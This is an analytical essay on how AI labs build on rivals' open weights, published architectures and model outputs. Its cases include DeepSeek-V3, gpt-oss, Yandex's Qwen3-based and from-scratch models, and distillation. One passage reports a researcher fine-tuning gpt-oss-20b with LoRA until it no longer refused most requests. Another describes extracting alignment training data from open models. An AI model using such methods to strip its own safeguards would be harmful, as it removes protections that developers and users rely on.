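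Outsiders have also learned from K3's weights. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) examines the parameters that control which earlier results each layer uses. The researchers found 187 sets of these parameters in the released files, one of which does nothing because the first layer has only one source to choose from. A report can explain how this mechanism works, but the researchers needed the weights to study how the trained model uses it.

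### Common ancestors

Some of these similarities could exist without copying, because all the labs read the same papers. DeepSeek also drew heavily on earlier work. Google researchers introduced the transformer and developed earlier models with many experts. Predicting several tokens at once came from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta, so if Meta adopted that feature from V3, it would be using a version of its own research.

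DeepSeek had already published latent attention and small experts in the report on its previous model, DeepSeek-V2, so rivals could have learned about both without V3.

EleutherAI's argument about Llama therefore holds for most of V3's individual parts, but it doesn't explain the sizes. K2, like V3, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, and nothing in the earlier papers would lead a lab to choose those numbers. Moonshot also says that it started from V3. Mistral Large 3 has half as many experts as V3, each twice as wide, which gives almost the same total and is unlikely to be a coincidence. The evidence that GigaChat 3 Ultra drew on V3 is weaker, because latent attention and multi-token prediction were both available elsewhere.

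It is harder to judge how much worse off Moonshot would have been without V3. Some of the alternatives Moonshot tried matched V3's design in small experiments, so it could probably have found a design about as good. But it would then have had to test an unproven architecture in a full training run. By the usual rule of thumb, K2's main run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than V3's. At the chip price DeepSeek assumed and with V3's efficiency, that would cost about $5 million. K2 probably cost more because Moonshot did not use 8-bit calculation. A failed run could have wasted most of that money and perhaps two months of work.

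## OpenAI's gpt-oss: weights released with the training method withheld

DeepSeek published V3 with a report detailed enough for others to rebuild the design. By contrast, when OpenAI released two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, it let anyone download the weights but said very little about how it had produced them. The release is therefore close to a test of what a rival gets from weights alone.

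### What OpenAI published

The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The Apache 2.0 licence lets other companies modify them and sell the results. OpenAI also released the tokenizer, code for running the models and a guide to the conversation format they use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture in about a page.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
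|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Total weights | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 |
| Size of the download | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |

The larger model did about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini, a paid model, on many reasoning tests. It solved 95.8% of the 2024 AIME problems without tools, compared with 79.8% for R1.

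The model card describes the training data in a few sentences. OpenAI trained on "trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and filtered out some hazardous material, especially on biological weapons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) adds that the text was mostly English. OpenAI then fine-tuned the models on examples and applied a large amount of reinforcement learning, in a process similar to the one it used for o4-mini. It did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the questions in any detail, and it did not release the base models.

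OpenAI did disclose that the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1. The number of training tokens is much harder to work out. An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but training typically achieves only a fraction of that. If OpenAI achieved 10% to 40%, the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token gives 25 to 98 trillion tokens. The true number would be lower if the 2.1 million hours include reinforcement learning.

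### A design made of known parts

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote shortly before the release that OpenAI had used only publicly known components. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Patel considered this a deliberate choice that let OpenAI release a useful model without giving away the intellectual property behind its best ones.

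The model card largely supports Patel on the architecture, since it cites published work for almost every part. Half the layers use full attention and the other half attend to only the last 128 tokens, an alternation OpenAI had already used in GPT-3. Goldman's article calls the routing mechanism proprietary and undisclosed, but the card describes it as a standard linear router that picks the four highest-scoring experts.

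Patel's view also covered training techniques, where it conflicts with OpenAI's announcement, which says the company used its most advanced methods for both pretraining and later training. Outsiders can't tell from the files which account is right. They also can't tell whether OpenAI left better architectural ideas out of gpt-oss or uses the same parts in its closed models.

Some details that the card omits are easy to recover. For example, it does not give the width of the experts, but it lists 114.71 billion weights in the expert layers of the larger model. Dividing by 36 layers and 128 experts gives about 24.9 million weights per expert, the number in three matrices of 2,880 by 2,880. The experts are therefore as wide as the rest of the network.

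The expert weights come in a four-bit format called MXFP4. Each weight can take only 15 values, and each group of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scale, so the average is 4.25 bits per weight. This is small enough for the larger model to fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI did the later training with the weights already in this format, so the model adapted to the rounding.

Two parts of the design were less common. One is a learned number b in each attention head, which lets the head ignore everything. In ordinary attention, the shares that a head gives to earlier tokens must add up to 100%, even if none of the tokens matter. In gpt-oss, the share of token j, which has the score a_j, is

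share_j = exp(a_j) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(a_k))

where the sum runs over all the tokens that the head can look at. Suppose there are three, each with a poor score of −3. Ordinary attention would give them a third each. With b at 0, each gets about 4%, and the remaining 87% goes nowhere.

The other part is a change to SwiGLU, the activation function inside each expert. SwiGLU calculates two lists of numbers from its input, a "gate" list and a "linear" list, passes the gate list through a smooth curve, and multiplies the two lists together. If a gate value and a linear value are both 50, the result is about 2,500, and values this large can destabilise training. OpenAI clamps both lists, cutting off values beyond a fixed limit. With a limit of 10, the result could not exceed 100. The card mentions the clamping only in a footnote, which calls the implementation "unconventional", but the code for running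 the model has to include the exact formula.

### What other labs did with the parts

The Chinese company Xiaomi adopted the attention bias. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's model, which has 309 billion weights, follows the gpt-oss design. Xiaomi wanted most layers to attend to only the last 128 tokens, which reduces the memory and computation for attention on long texts nearly sixfold but can make a model worse. The company tested the bias on a smaller model with 32 billion weights.

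| Test | Full attention in every layer | Mostly 128-token windows | The same windows with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.2 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 10.3 |

The bias made up for the losses from the short windows, and the design slightly outperformed full attention while using less compute. But *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tried a bias modelled on gpt-oss in its own architecture, found no consistent improvement and left it out. In several heads, a lot of attention still went to the first token of the text, where unneeded attention tends to go.

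The clamped activation also had mixed results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had sudden jumps in training loss, and that clamping removed the extreme values without making the model worse. DeepSeek credits OpenAI for the technique and used it throughout the training of both V4 models, with limits of 10. *PowLU* (2026) tests a new activation function against several baselines, including the clamped one.

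The Russian technology company Yandex tried clamping for a similar reason, after the outputs of the experts grew rapidly and the loss jumped in a preliminary run. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the clamped function, as implemented in gpt-oss, lowered benchmark scores, and that Yandex solved the problem another way. Yandex also points out that once a value is beyond a hard limit, small changes to the weights that produced it don't affect the output, so those weights get no correction from that example.

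DeepSeek and Yandex used different data and model sizes, and DeepSeek chose its own limits, so it is hard to say why they disagree. Whatever the reason, a rival that finds a new component in a released model still has to run experiments to learn whether it helps.

These labs needed only the formulas for this, not the trained weights. A paper could have supplied the formulas, but OpenAI had left the architecture out of its GPT-4 report and might well have kept this one private too if it had not been releasing the weights. The weights themselves are useful for studying how a component behaves after training. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found, by running gpt-oss-20b, that unusually large values still built up at the first token despite the learned bias. The suspected reason is that the model still uses that token to store information that the bias can't hold.

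### Clues about the training data

The model's first table holds a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length (norm) of each row. About 936 rows were very short. They belong mostly to reserved tokens and to bytes that normal text never contains, so the model probably never saw them in training.

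Such rows could in principle reveal how long OpenAI trained the model. In many training runs, a rule called weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so an unused row gets shorter by a factor of

1 − η × λ

per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, for instance, the row would lose half its length in about 23,000 steps. But if η were twice as large, the same loss would take only half as many steps, and OpenAI has published neither number.

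Finke found many Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites among the longest rows. All OpenAI's main models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 share nearly the same vocabulary, so Finke could use the gpt-oss weights to choose phrases and then test them on GPT-5 as well. Finke asked the models, four times each, to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows. The models recognised some of them, including an explicit one. A model would have no way to know the meaning of a token it had never seen in training, so this is good evidence that these phrases were in the training data.

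Tokens that the models recognised tended to have more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448. Finke treats this as only weak evidence that OpenAI had collected text from GitHub, because a phrase that is common there may also be common elsewhere.

A commenter objected that many things affect the length of a row, and that the reasoning about unused tokens fails if the model uses one table for both input and output. The second objection doesn't apply, because the model has two separate tables. One table of 201,088 tokens by 2,880 numbers would have 579 million entries, and the model card lists 1.16 billion. But OpenAI may not have applied weight decay to either table.

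People had already noticed the odd phrases without access to any weights. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) cites a report from that year about spam and pornography in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary, and *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) used the vocabulary to estimate how much of GPT-4o's Chinese training text was such material. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the estimate. The weights made it easier to find the tokens worth testing, but knowing that OpenAI's filters missed some spam doesn't help a rival much.

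It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI trained gpt-oss mainly on text written by other models. The blogger Goedecke guessed that it did, because the models do so well on benchmarks and because Sébastien Bubeck, who had worked on Microsoft's Phi models, moved to OpenAI in late 2024. Microsoft trained the Phi models largely on synthetic text. OpenAI lists Bubeck as a contributor to gpt-oss, but he is one of well over a hundred. The guess is plausible, but even if it is right, a rival still wouldn't know what the synthetic text contained.

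### Getting back to a base model

Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, tried to undo the later training. He finished less than two weeks after the release, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025). Morris assumed that the weights still held most of what the model had learned in pretraining, so a small correction might be enough to make it continue ordinary text again.

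Morris used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a 2,880-by-2,880 matrix, which contains 8.3 million numbers, the addition is the product of two thin matrices. At the rank of 16 that Morris chose, these contain only 92,160 numbers in total. Morris applied LoRA to the expert layers at three depths, training additions equal in number to about 0.3% of the model's weights, and used about 20,000 web documents. The training took four days on eight chips, which would cost around $3,000 at $4 per chip-hour.

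The new model continued text without reasoning first and no longer refused most requests. It reproduced passages from three of the six books that Morris tried, so it still had some text memorized from pretraining. But it sometimes still acted like a polite assistant if the prompt looked like a conversation. Morris claimed only to have recovered the base model's pattern of outputs "with some error", not its weights. Outsiders can't measure that error without OpenAI's base model for comparison.

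A lab that wants to train gpt-oss further lacks the real base model and has to start from four-bit weights. It can convert them to a more precise format, but this doesn't restore the information lost in rounding. Despite these inconveniences, labs can still build on gpt-oss. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026), for example, starts from the released models and makes them faster. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it can't revoke anyone's access after the release, even if they fine-tune the model to cause harm.

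### How much of the recipe the outputs carry

OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning partly to keep competitors from using it. With gpt-oss, anyone can read the full reasoning and generate as much of it as their chips allow, and other labs have since trained their own models on the output of OpenAI's open models. If a model's answers contain much of what went into its training, withholding the training method protects less than it seems to.

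*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that a model's weights can reveal data from its later training. Developers usually wait until later training to introduce the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. When the researchers gave a model only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue, it tended to produce questions and answers like those it had seen in that training.

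The researchers tested this on OLMo 2, whose developers had published the training data. They generated a million samples and used another model to find the real training example most similar to each one. Some pairs were nearly identical, such as a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same calculation and correct answer but different wrong options. They conservatively estimated that comparing spelling alone would have missed at least nine-tenths of the matches. They also trained a base model on the extracted examples, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

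Barbero and colleagues did not test gpt-oss, and could not have compared the results with OpenAI's secret data if they had. A rival would not need that comparison, since it only cares whether the examples improve its own model. The method also gives open weights an advantage over a paid service, because a provider normally adds the markers itself and does not let customers control them.

But example questions and answers do not show how OpenAI scored answers during reinforcement learning, which settings it used or which experiments failed. The DAPO team had DeepSeek's published method and still fell 17 points short until it worked out such details itself. A lab that trains on the outputs of gpt-oss can expect to get closer to gpt-oss, but it would still need its own method to improve much further.

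OpenAI thus withheld most of its training method and released a design that was already mostly public. Once it released usable weights, it could not stop rivals from building on them or learning from their outputs. It could only limit how much rivals gained by choosing which model to release. Two days after gpt-oss, it launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept that model's weights private.

Google does much the same with Gemma 4, a newer open-weight model, while keeping its leading Gemini models closed. But Google has published a summary of Gemma 4's training data, as European Union law now requires of developers of general-purpose models. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a research group's survey of these summaries, gives Google's summary a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. The group found summaries for several of OpenAI's closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, but none for gpt-oss.

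## Yandex: from borrowed weights to borrowed designs

Yandex, which runs Russia's largest search engine, released two large language models within a year. It made the first by downloading Alibaba's Qwen3 and training it further. It trained the second from random weights, using design ideas that other labs had published. Because the same company built both models for the same product, the two kinds of help are easier than usual to compare.

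### Continued training of Qwen3

Yandex launched Alice AI, a new version of its assistant, on 28 October 2025. It built the assistant's language model from Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Alibaba had released six months earlier under the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba's Qwen team said when it released the model that it wanted organisations around the world to build on its models.

A lab that continues another's pretraining starts with a model that can already write grammatically, do arithmetic, program and recall many facts, so the lab can concentrate on what the model lacks. For Yandex that was mainly Russian. Yandex says it trained on "several trillion tokens" but gives no exact number.

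Alibaba did not publish the base version of this model, although it did for some smaller ones. Users asked for it in a Hugging Face thread, *Two of the base models are missing*. Yandex's report links to the finished model, so Yandex apparently resumed pretraining on a model that had already been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### How much computing came with the weights

The rule of six operations per active weight per token gives a rough comparison of the training compute Alibaba and Yandex each used. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion weights per token and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). More than 30 trillion were general text, about 5 trillion had a higher share of science, code and reasoning, and a few hundred billion came from long documents.

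The table uses 2 trillion and 5 trillion as low and high guesses for Yandex's "several trillion". The last column assumes 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 35% of their theoretical speed.

| Training run | Active weights | Tokens | Operations | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen3 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 157 |
| Yandex's continued pretraining, low guess | 22 billion | 2 trillion | 2.6 × 10²³ | 9 |
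| Yandex's continued pretraining, high guess | 22 billion | 5 trillion | 6.6 × 10²³ | 22 |
| Yandex's new model, main stage | 3 billion | 17.5 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 10 |

Alibaba and Yandex trained the same network, so each company's share of the computing depends only on how many tokens it used. On the low guess for Yandex's tokens, Alibaba accounted for 36 of 38 trillion, or 95%. On the high guess, Alibaba's share was 88%. Yandex therefore got roughly nine-tenths of the computing in its first model by downloading Alibaba's weights.

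The new model's main run used as much computation as continued pretraining on 2.4 trillion tokens would have. That is between 0.5 and 1.2 times what Yandex used to train Qwen3 further, depending on what "several" means, and a fifteenth of what Alibaba used.

These figures leave out trial runs, Qwen3's later training and the extra computation for attention over long texts, but they are good enough for a comparison of this size.

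Yandex saved only a modest amount of money. Alibaba's training run would have cost about $8 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, which Yandex could have afforded. Chips may have been harder to get, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced ones to Russia since 2022. An earlier Yandex model, YandexGPT 5 Lite, had 8 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to systems-analysis.ru's *YandexGPT (language model)*. Training it therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a sixth of Qwen3's total. Yandex's larger closed models may have taken more.

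The weights also reflected a lot of work by Alibaba on training data. Alibaba used one model to extract text from PDFs and another to clean it up. It also generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code, and labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject and educational value. The Qwen Team's report describes this work in a few paragraphs, but with the report alone, Yandex would have had to repeat it. API access would have given Yandex the model's answers but not a network it could train further.

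### A new model with a familiar outline

Yandex released its second model, AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base, on 21 September 2026. Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026) describes it as an experimental version for testing the architecture of a future reasoning model. Development took about six months, including rebuilding the training data.

Darth Sahara (2026), in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*, stresses that Yandex used nobody else's weights. A Yandex spokesperson went further, saying that the model contained no foreign third-party components, according to Sputnik's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026).

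That is hard to reconcile with Yandex's own technical report, which credits Moonshot AI for two of the main parts of the network and DeepSeek-V3 for the method of balancing the experts. Yandex started its experiments from the architecture of Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025. LLM Stats' *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Base* lists that model's dimensions, and most of them match those of Yandex's model.

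| | Qwen3-Next | Yandex's new model |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 80 billion | 80 billion |
| Active per token | about 3 billion | about 3 billion |
| Experts per layer | 512 | 512 |
| Experts used per token | 10, plus one shared | 10, plus one shared |
| Three-quarters of the layers | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Pretraining tokens | 15 trillion | about 18 trillion |

*Alibaba's new model uses hybrid attention layers and a sparse MoE architecture* reports that Alibaba released two finished versions of Qwen3-Next. Users, including ricardo-rei in *No base model*, asked for the base weights here too. The lack of base weights would have been a nuisance for anyone planning more pretraining, but it made no difference to a lab that only wanted the design.

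### Two methods from Moonshot

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the fixed-size memory in most of Kimi K3's layers, is a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, set out the two in the same notation. The memory is a matrix W that returns a value when the layer multiplies it by a key. For each new token, with key k and value v, the layer first fades the old memory to get W′ and then corrects it:

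W_new = W′ + β × (v − W′k) × kᵀ

The faded memory already returns W′k for this key, so the layer writes only the difference. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it writes.

Gated DeltaNet fades the memory by multiplying all of W by one number, while KDA uses a separate number for each part of the key. Suppose a tiny memory holds 10 under one key and 4 under another, and a new token assigns the value 6 to the second key, with β at 1. If Gated DeltaNet fades everything by half, the memory becomes 5 and 2, and the correction makes it 5 and 6. KDA can store the 6 without weakening the first entry. If it fades only the second entry, to a tenth of its size, the memory becomes 10 and 0.4, and the correction makes it 10 and 6.

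Moonshot's other method, Attention Residuals, changes how layers are connected. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a late layer receives the sum of everything before it. With Attention Residuals, each layer compares a learned query with the earlier outputs and takes a weighted average of them, giving more weight to better matches. Yandex used a version that needs fewer computing resources because it groups the network's 96 layers (48 attention layers and 48 expert layers) into blocks of eight. A late layer then averages about a dozen items instead of nearly a hundred.

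Yandex tested each method separately on models with 5 to 15 billion weights.

| Change | Fall in loss | Gains on benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet replaced by KDA | about 0.02 | mathematics 2–6, MMLU-Pro 5, educational tasks 2–4 |
| Ordinary sums replaced by Attention Residuals | about 0.017 | MMLU-Pro about 3, GSM8K 4.9, several educational tests 4–5 |

The first result has some outside support. Cerruti and colleagues at ETH Zurich compared several kinds of attention in models with 350 million weights, and KDA trained with the Muon optimiser reached the lowest loss. However, their models were more than 200 times smaller than Yandex's.

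The Muon optimiser was the third borrowed part. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, whereas Muon processes a whole matrix of corrections at once. This is awkward in large training runs because engineers split each matrix across many chips. Yandex wrote software that collects the pieces of a matrix on one chip, does the calculation and sends the results back while the next matrix is on its way. This roughly halved the time per optimiser step.

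Yandex did not need Moonshot's weights for any of this. It cites papers for all three methods, and Moonshot had published its code for running KDA efficiently on chips, according to the *Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B-Base* model card. The trained models may have helped a little as evidence. *Kimi K3* uses both KDA and Attention Residuals at 2.8 trillion weights, so a lab considering these methods in the summer of 2026 could see that they worked at a much larger scale than its own.

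### What each change contributed

Yandex also ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time to measure what each part contributes. It trained four versions of the 80-billion-weight model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. The first used the Qwen3-Next architecture with an older data mix and older hyperparameters. The second switched to Yandex's new data, the third also used its new architecture, and the fourth added its new hyperparameters.

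| Average score (%) | Starting point | New data | New architecture | New hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, medicine and law | 55.25 | 60.08 | 61.35 | 62.30 |
| Mathematics | 68.83 | 72.77 | 72.07 | 75.40 |
| Programming | 74.68 | 79.20 | 81.98 | 80.73 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 53.35 | 55.75 | 59.05 | 58.05 |
| Overall | 63.03 | 66.95 | 68.61 | 69.12 |

The overall score rose by 6.09 points. The data accounted for 3.92 of them, the architecture for 1.66 and the hyperparameters for 0.51. New data was also the only change that improved all 13 individual scores.

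So the biggest gain came from the part that Yandex could borrow least. Yandex searched its own web index for pages that its training data lacked. In one check, it looked up pages that would help answer a set of factual questions and found that more than 60% of those pages were missing from its final data. It had never collected about two-thirds of the missing pages, and its own filters had removed the rest. Other labs' publications helped with technique. For example, Yandex based its 19 ways of rewriting mathematical text partly on methods from Nvidia and another open dataset.

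The first version already had Alibaba's design, with its 512 small experts and mixed attention layers. The architecture's 1.66 points therefore measure how much the later changes improved on a strong published design. They don't show how Yandex would have done without one. I expect having such a design to make a larger difference than the later changes did, but nobody has run that experiment.

Yandex tested the new architecture with the old hyperparameters, which may have suited the old architecture better. The three gains might have been different if it had changed the hyperparameters first. Yandex also reports only one run per version, so we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance, and chance could explain a gain as small as 0.51. The last change improved mathematics but lowered the English MMLU-Pro score by 4.1 points.

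KDA had improved mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points in the smaller models, but in the ablation the average mathematics score fell slightly with the new architecture. Each of the ablation's four runs was about a ninth as long as the final model's main run. Together they took 1.4 × 10²³ operations, nearly half as many as the main run.

### Problems that other labs' reports did not solve

After rejecting OpenAI's clamped activation, Yandex still had to stop its experts' outputs from growing rapidly. It had not seen this problem in smaller models, but it reproduced the failure in a network of the same width with fewer layers, where testing solutions took much less compute.

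Two other published remedies, a penalty on the router's scores and DeepSeek-V3's balancing method, also did not help, though Yandex kept the balancing method because it improved benchmark scores. A third, adding learned gates after the normalisation steps, worked in combination with Attention Residuals but slowed training by about 5%.

Yandex finally added a penalty on the expert layers' outputs themselves. For a token whose outputs are x₁, x₂ and so on, the penalty is

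(log Σ exp(x_j))²

The logarithm of the sum is close to the largest output. If the outputs are 1, 2 and 5, the penalty is about 26, but if the 5 grows to 50, the penalty is about 2,500. Training therefore strongly discourages large positive outputs and barely affects ordinary ones. An output of −50 adds almost nothing to the sum, so the penalty does not directly limit large negative outputs. The formula resembles the router penalty that had failed, but it is applied in a different place. This penalty kept the run stable without lowering scores or slowing training.

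Yandex also had to find its own learning rate. Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 at nearly the same rate as DeepSeek-V3, but of the public reports Yandex reviewed, only the AI company Poolside's report on its Laguna models gave an explicit formula for the best rate. For batches of 33 million tokens, the formula gives 0.00016, or about 0.00032 after a rough adjustment for a different training schedule. Yandex's small experiments first pointed to 0.00051 and later to 0.00082, the rate it used.

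The estimate rose because Yandex changed how it measured success. Labs commonly look for the settings that give the lowest loss on text held back from the training data. Yandex tested one prediction of these settings by halving the batch size and recalculating the learning rate. If the prediction had been right, this should not have helped, but the model improved on ten benchmarks, got worse on one, and did not change significantly on the other 48. Yandex then found only 42% agreement between ranking models by this loss and ranking them by benchmark scores. Agreement rose as high as 94% when Yandex measured the loss on other texts, such as selected code.

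Even the new estimate has a margin of ±0.00021. Yandex does not report a full run at Poolside's rate, so it is unclear how much worse that run would have been.

Some of what Yandex had learned from working with Qwen3 also failed to carry over to training from scratch. For the first Alice model, it had rewritten encyclopedia articles and other useful sources in several styles, so that the same fact appeared in different wording. In a short experiment, this raised the score on HardMultiQA, its test of difficult factual questions, by about 6 points. The expected gains did not appear in longer runs on much more text, which Yandex attributes to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the data. It had to extend the rewriting to about 30% of its much larger collection of factual web pages, which helped to raise the score by about 5 points in a longer run. A lab that has only continued training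 other labs' models may have a good deal to relearn when it trains its own from scratch.

### How the two models compare

Yandex's report gives scores for both models on 20 tests, and the new model is ahead on 16. The new model has about a third as many weights in total and a seventh as many active per token.

| Test | First model, from Qwen3 | New model, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| WikiWebFacts (short factual questions, Russian) | 86.2 | 86.5 |
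| HardMultiQA (harder factual questions, Russian) | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| Law (Russian) | 46.5 | 49.6 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions, English) | 84.0 | 79.0 |
| Russian school-leaving exam | 93.3 | 90.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions, English) | 68.2 | 66.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 72.6 | 91.1 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 49.8 | 48.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (algorithmic programming) | 15.4 | 50.5 |
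| LongMemEval (long conversations) | 31.4 | 64.6 |

The two models perform similarly on Russian facts, and the first does better on English trivia, perhaps because it is larger and can store more facts. The new model is far better at mathematics, algorithms and long texts.

Part of that lead comes from a final training stage of 280 billion tokens of worked reasoning and examples of tool use. Before this stage, the new model solved 33.3% of the 2026 AIME problems in at least one of 32 attempts, and afterwards it solved 96.7%. But it had already scored 86.6% on MATH-500, well above the first model, so the reasoning stage does not explain the whole lead. Yandex also wrote several of the Russian tests itself and used them to guide its work on the data, which probably favours the new model somewhat.

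Yandex still needed Qwen3 in 2025. In October of that year, neither KDA's published code nor the Attention Residuals paper had been available long enough to use in that year's model, and Qwen3-Next was a month old. Qwen3's weights gave Yandex a strong product about 11 months before it had its own replacement, which is a base model that still needs further training before it can serve as an assistant.

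### ChatBIT and Cursor

Other developers have also started from a rival's weights, but the amount of training they added has varied widely. In November 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a military question-answering model that Chinese researchers had built from a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record had 1,000 tokens, that would be 100 million tokens, at most 0.01% of what Meta had used to train the original. Meta said its terms prohibited military use, but it had no practical way to enforce them once the researchers had the files.

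Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, did a much larger share of the training itself when it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It launched its Composer 2 coding model in March 2026 without mentioning Kimi, but users soon spotted the name in a model identifier. Lee Robinson of Cursor then confirmed that the company had started from an open model. He said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final version, compared with around nine-tenths for Yandex's first model. Using Moonshot's weights let Cursor avoid pretraining and spend most of its effort on later training for programming.

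### Export rules

US export regulations have long excluded technology and software published for anyone to obtain, including papers and downloads. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added a control on model weights, but it exempted published weights and applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 20 times as many as Qwen3. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

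Chip restrictions therefore do little to stop a lab from using computing that another company has already done. A Russian company may struggle to buy enough chips to train a model like Qwen3, but it can download Qwen3's weights.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

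Under the draft, Yandex could keep using Qwen3 and Moonshot's published methods. A future Chinese model would need a simplified licence, which the ministry could delay or refuse. A delay or refusal would hurt a lab that depends on new weights more than one that can train its own model from published designs.

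## Muse Spark and Kimi K3: open and closed models used as teachers

Yandex needed Qwen3's weights because it wanted to train that network further. A lab can also train its own model on the text a rival's model writes. Meta used open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google as teachers in this way for Muse Spark, a closed model launched in April 2026. In July the White House accused Moonshot of doing the same with Anthropic's closed model Fable to make Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, Moonshot learned from Fable without having its weights, which it could not download.

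### Two forms of distillation

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues formally introduced distillation in 2015, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Distillation was originally a way to make a small, cheap "student" model behave like a larger "teacher". Labs now use the term for two different procedures.

In the simpler procedure, the teacher answers many questions and the student trains on the written answers. For each token, training tries to reduce the loss

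L_answer = −log q(y)

where y is the token that the teacher wrote and q(y) is the probability that the student gave it. Pretraining uses the same formula on ordinary text.

In the other procedure, the student tries to match the probability that the teacher gives to every token in the vocabulary. A common loss for this is

L_full = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

where the sum runs over all tokens w, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The loss is zero only when the two models agree exactly.

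Suppose the text so far is "The soup is too" and the vocabulary has only three words. The teacher happens to write "hot". The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes the student's score for a word up or down. This push equals the target probability minus the student's probability.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from the written answer | Push from the full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
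| hot | 70% | 40% | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| salty | 25% | 20% | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| loud | 5% | 40% | −0.40 | −0.35 |

With natural logarithms, L_answer is −log 0.4, or about 0.92, and L_full is 0.39 + 0.06 − 0.10, or about 0.34. Training on the written answer makes the student less likely to say "salty", although the teacher assigns that word a higher probability than the student does. Training on the full probabilities corrects the student's probabilities for all three words at once.

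A lab could get nearly the same correction from written answers by asking the teacher 100 times, because about 25 of the answers would say "salty". But a long answer has thousands of tokens, and each choice of token changes what can follow, so no lab could sample every possible continuation. The teacher's full probabilities contain far more information, which for gpt-oss would be 201,088 numbers for every token.

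Anyone with access to a model's website or API can collect its written answers. To get the full probabilities, a lab normally has to run the teacher itself, which requires the weights. Some APIs return probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which a lab can use as a rough substitute. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) explains the accusation against Moonshot in terms of full probabilities, but Anthropic's complaints are about exchanges with Claude, which produce written answers.

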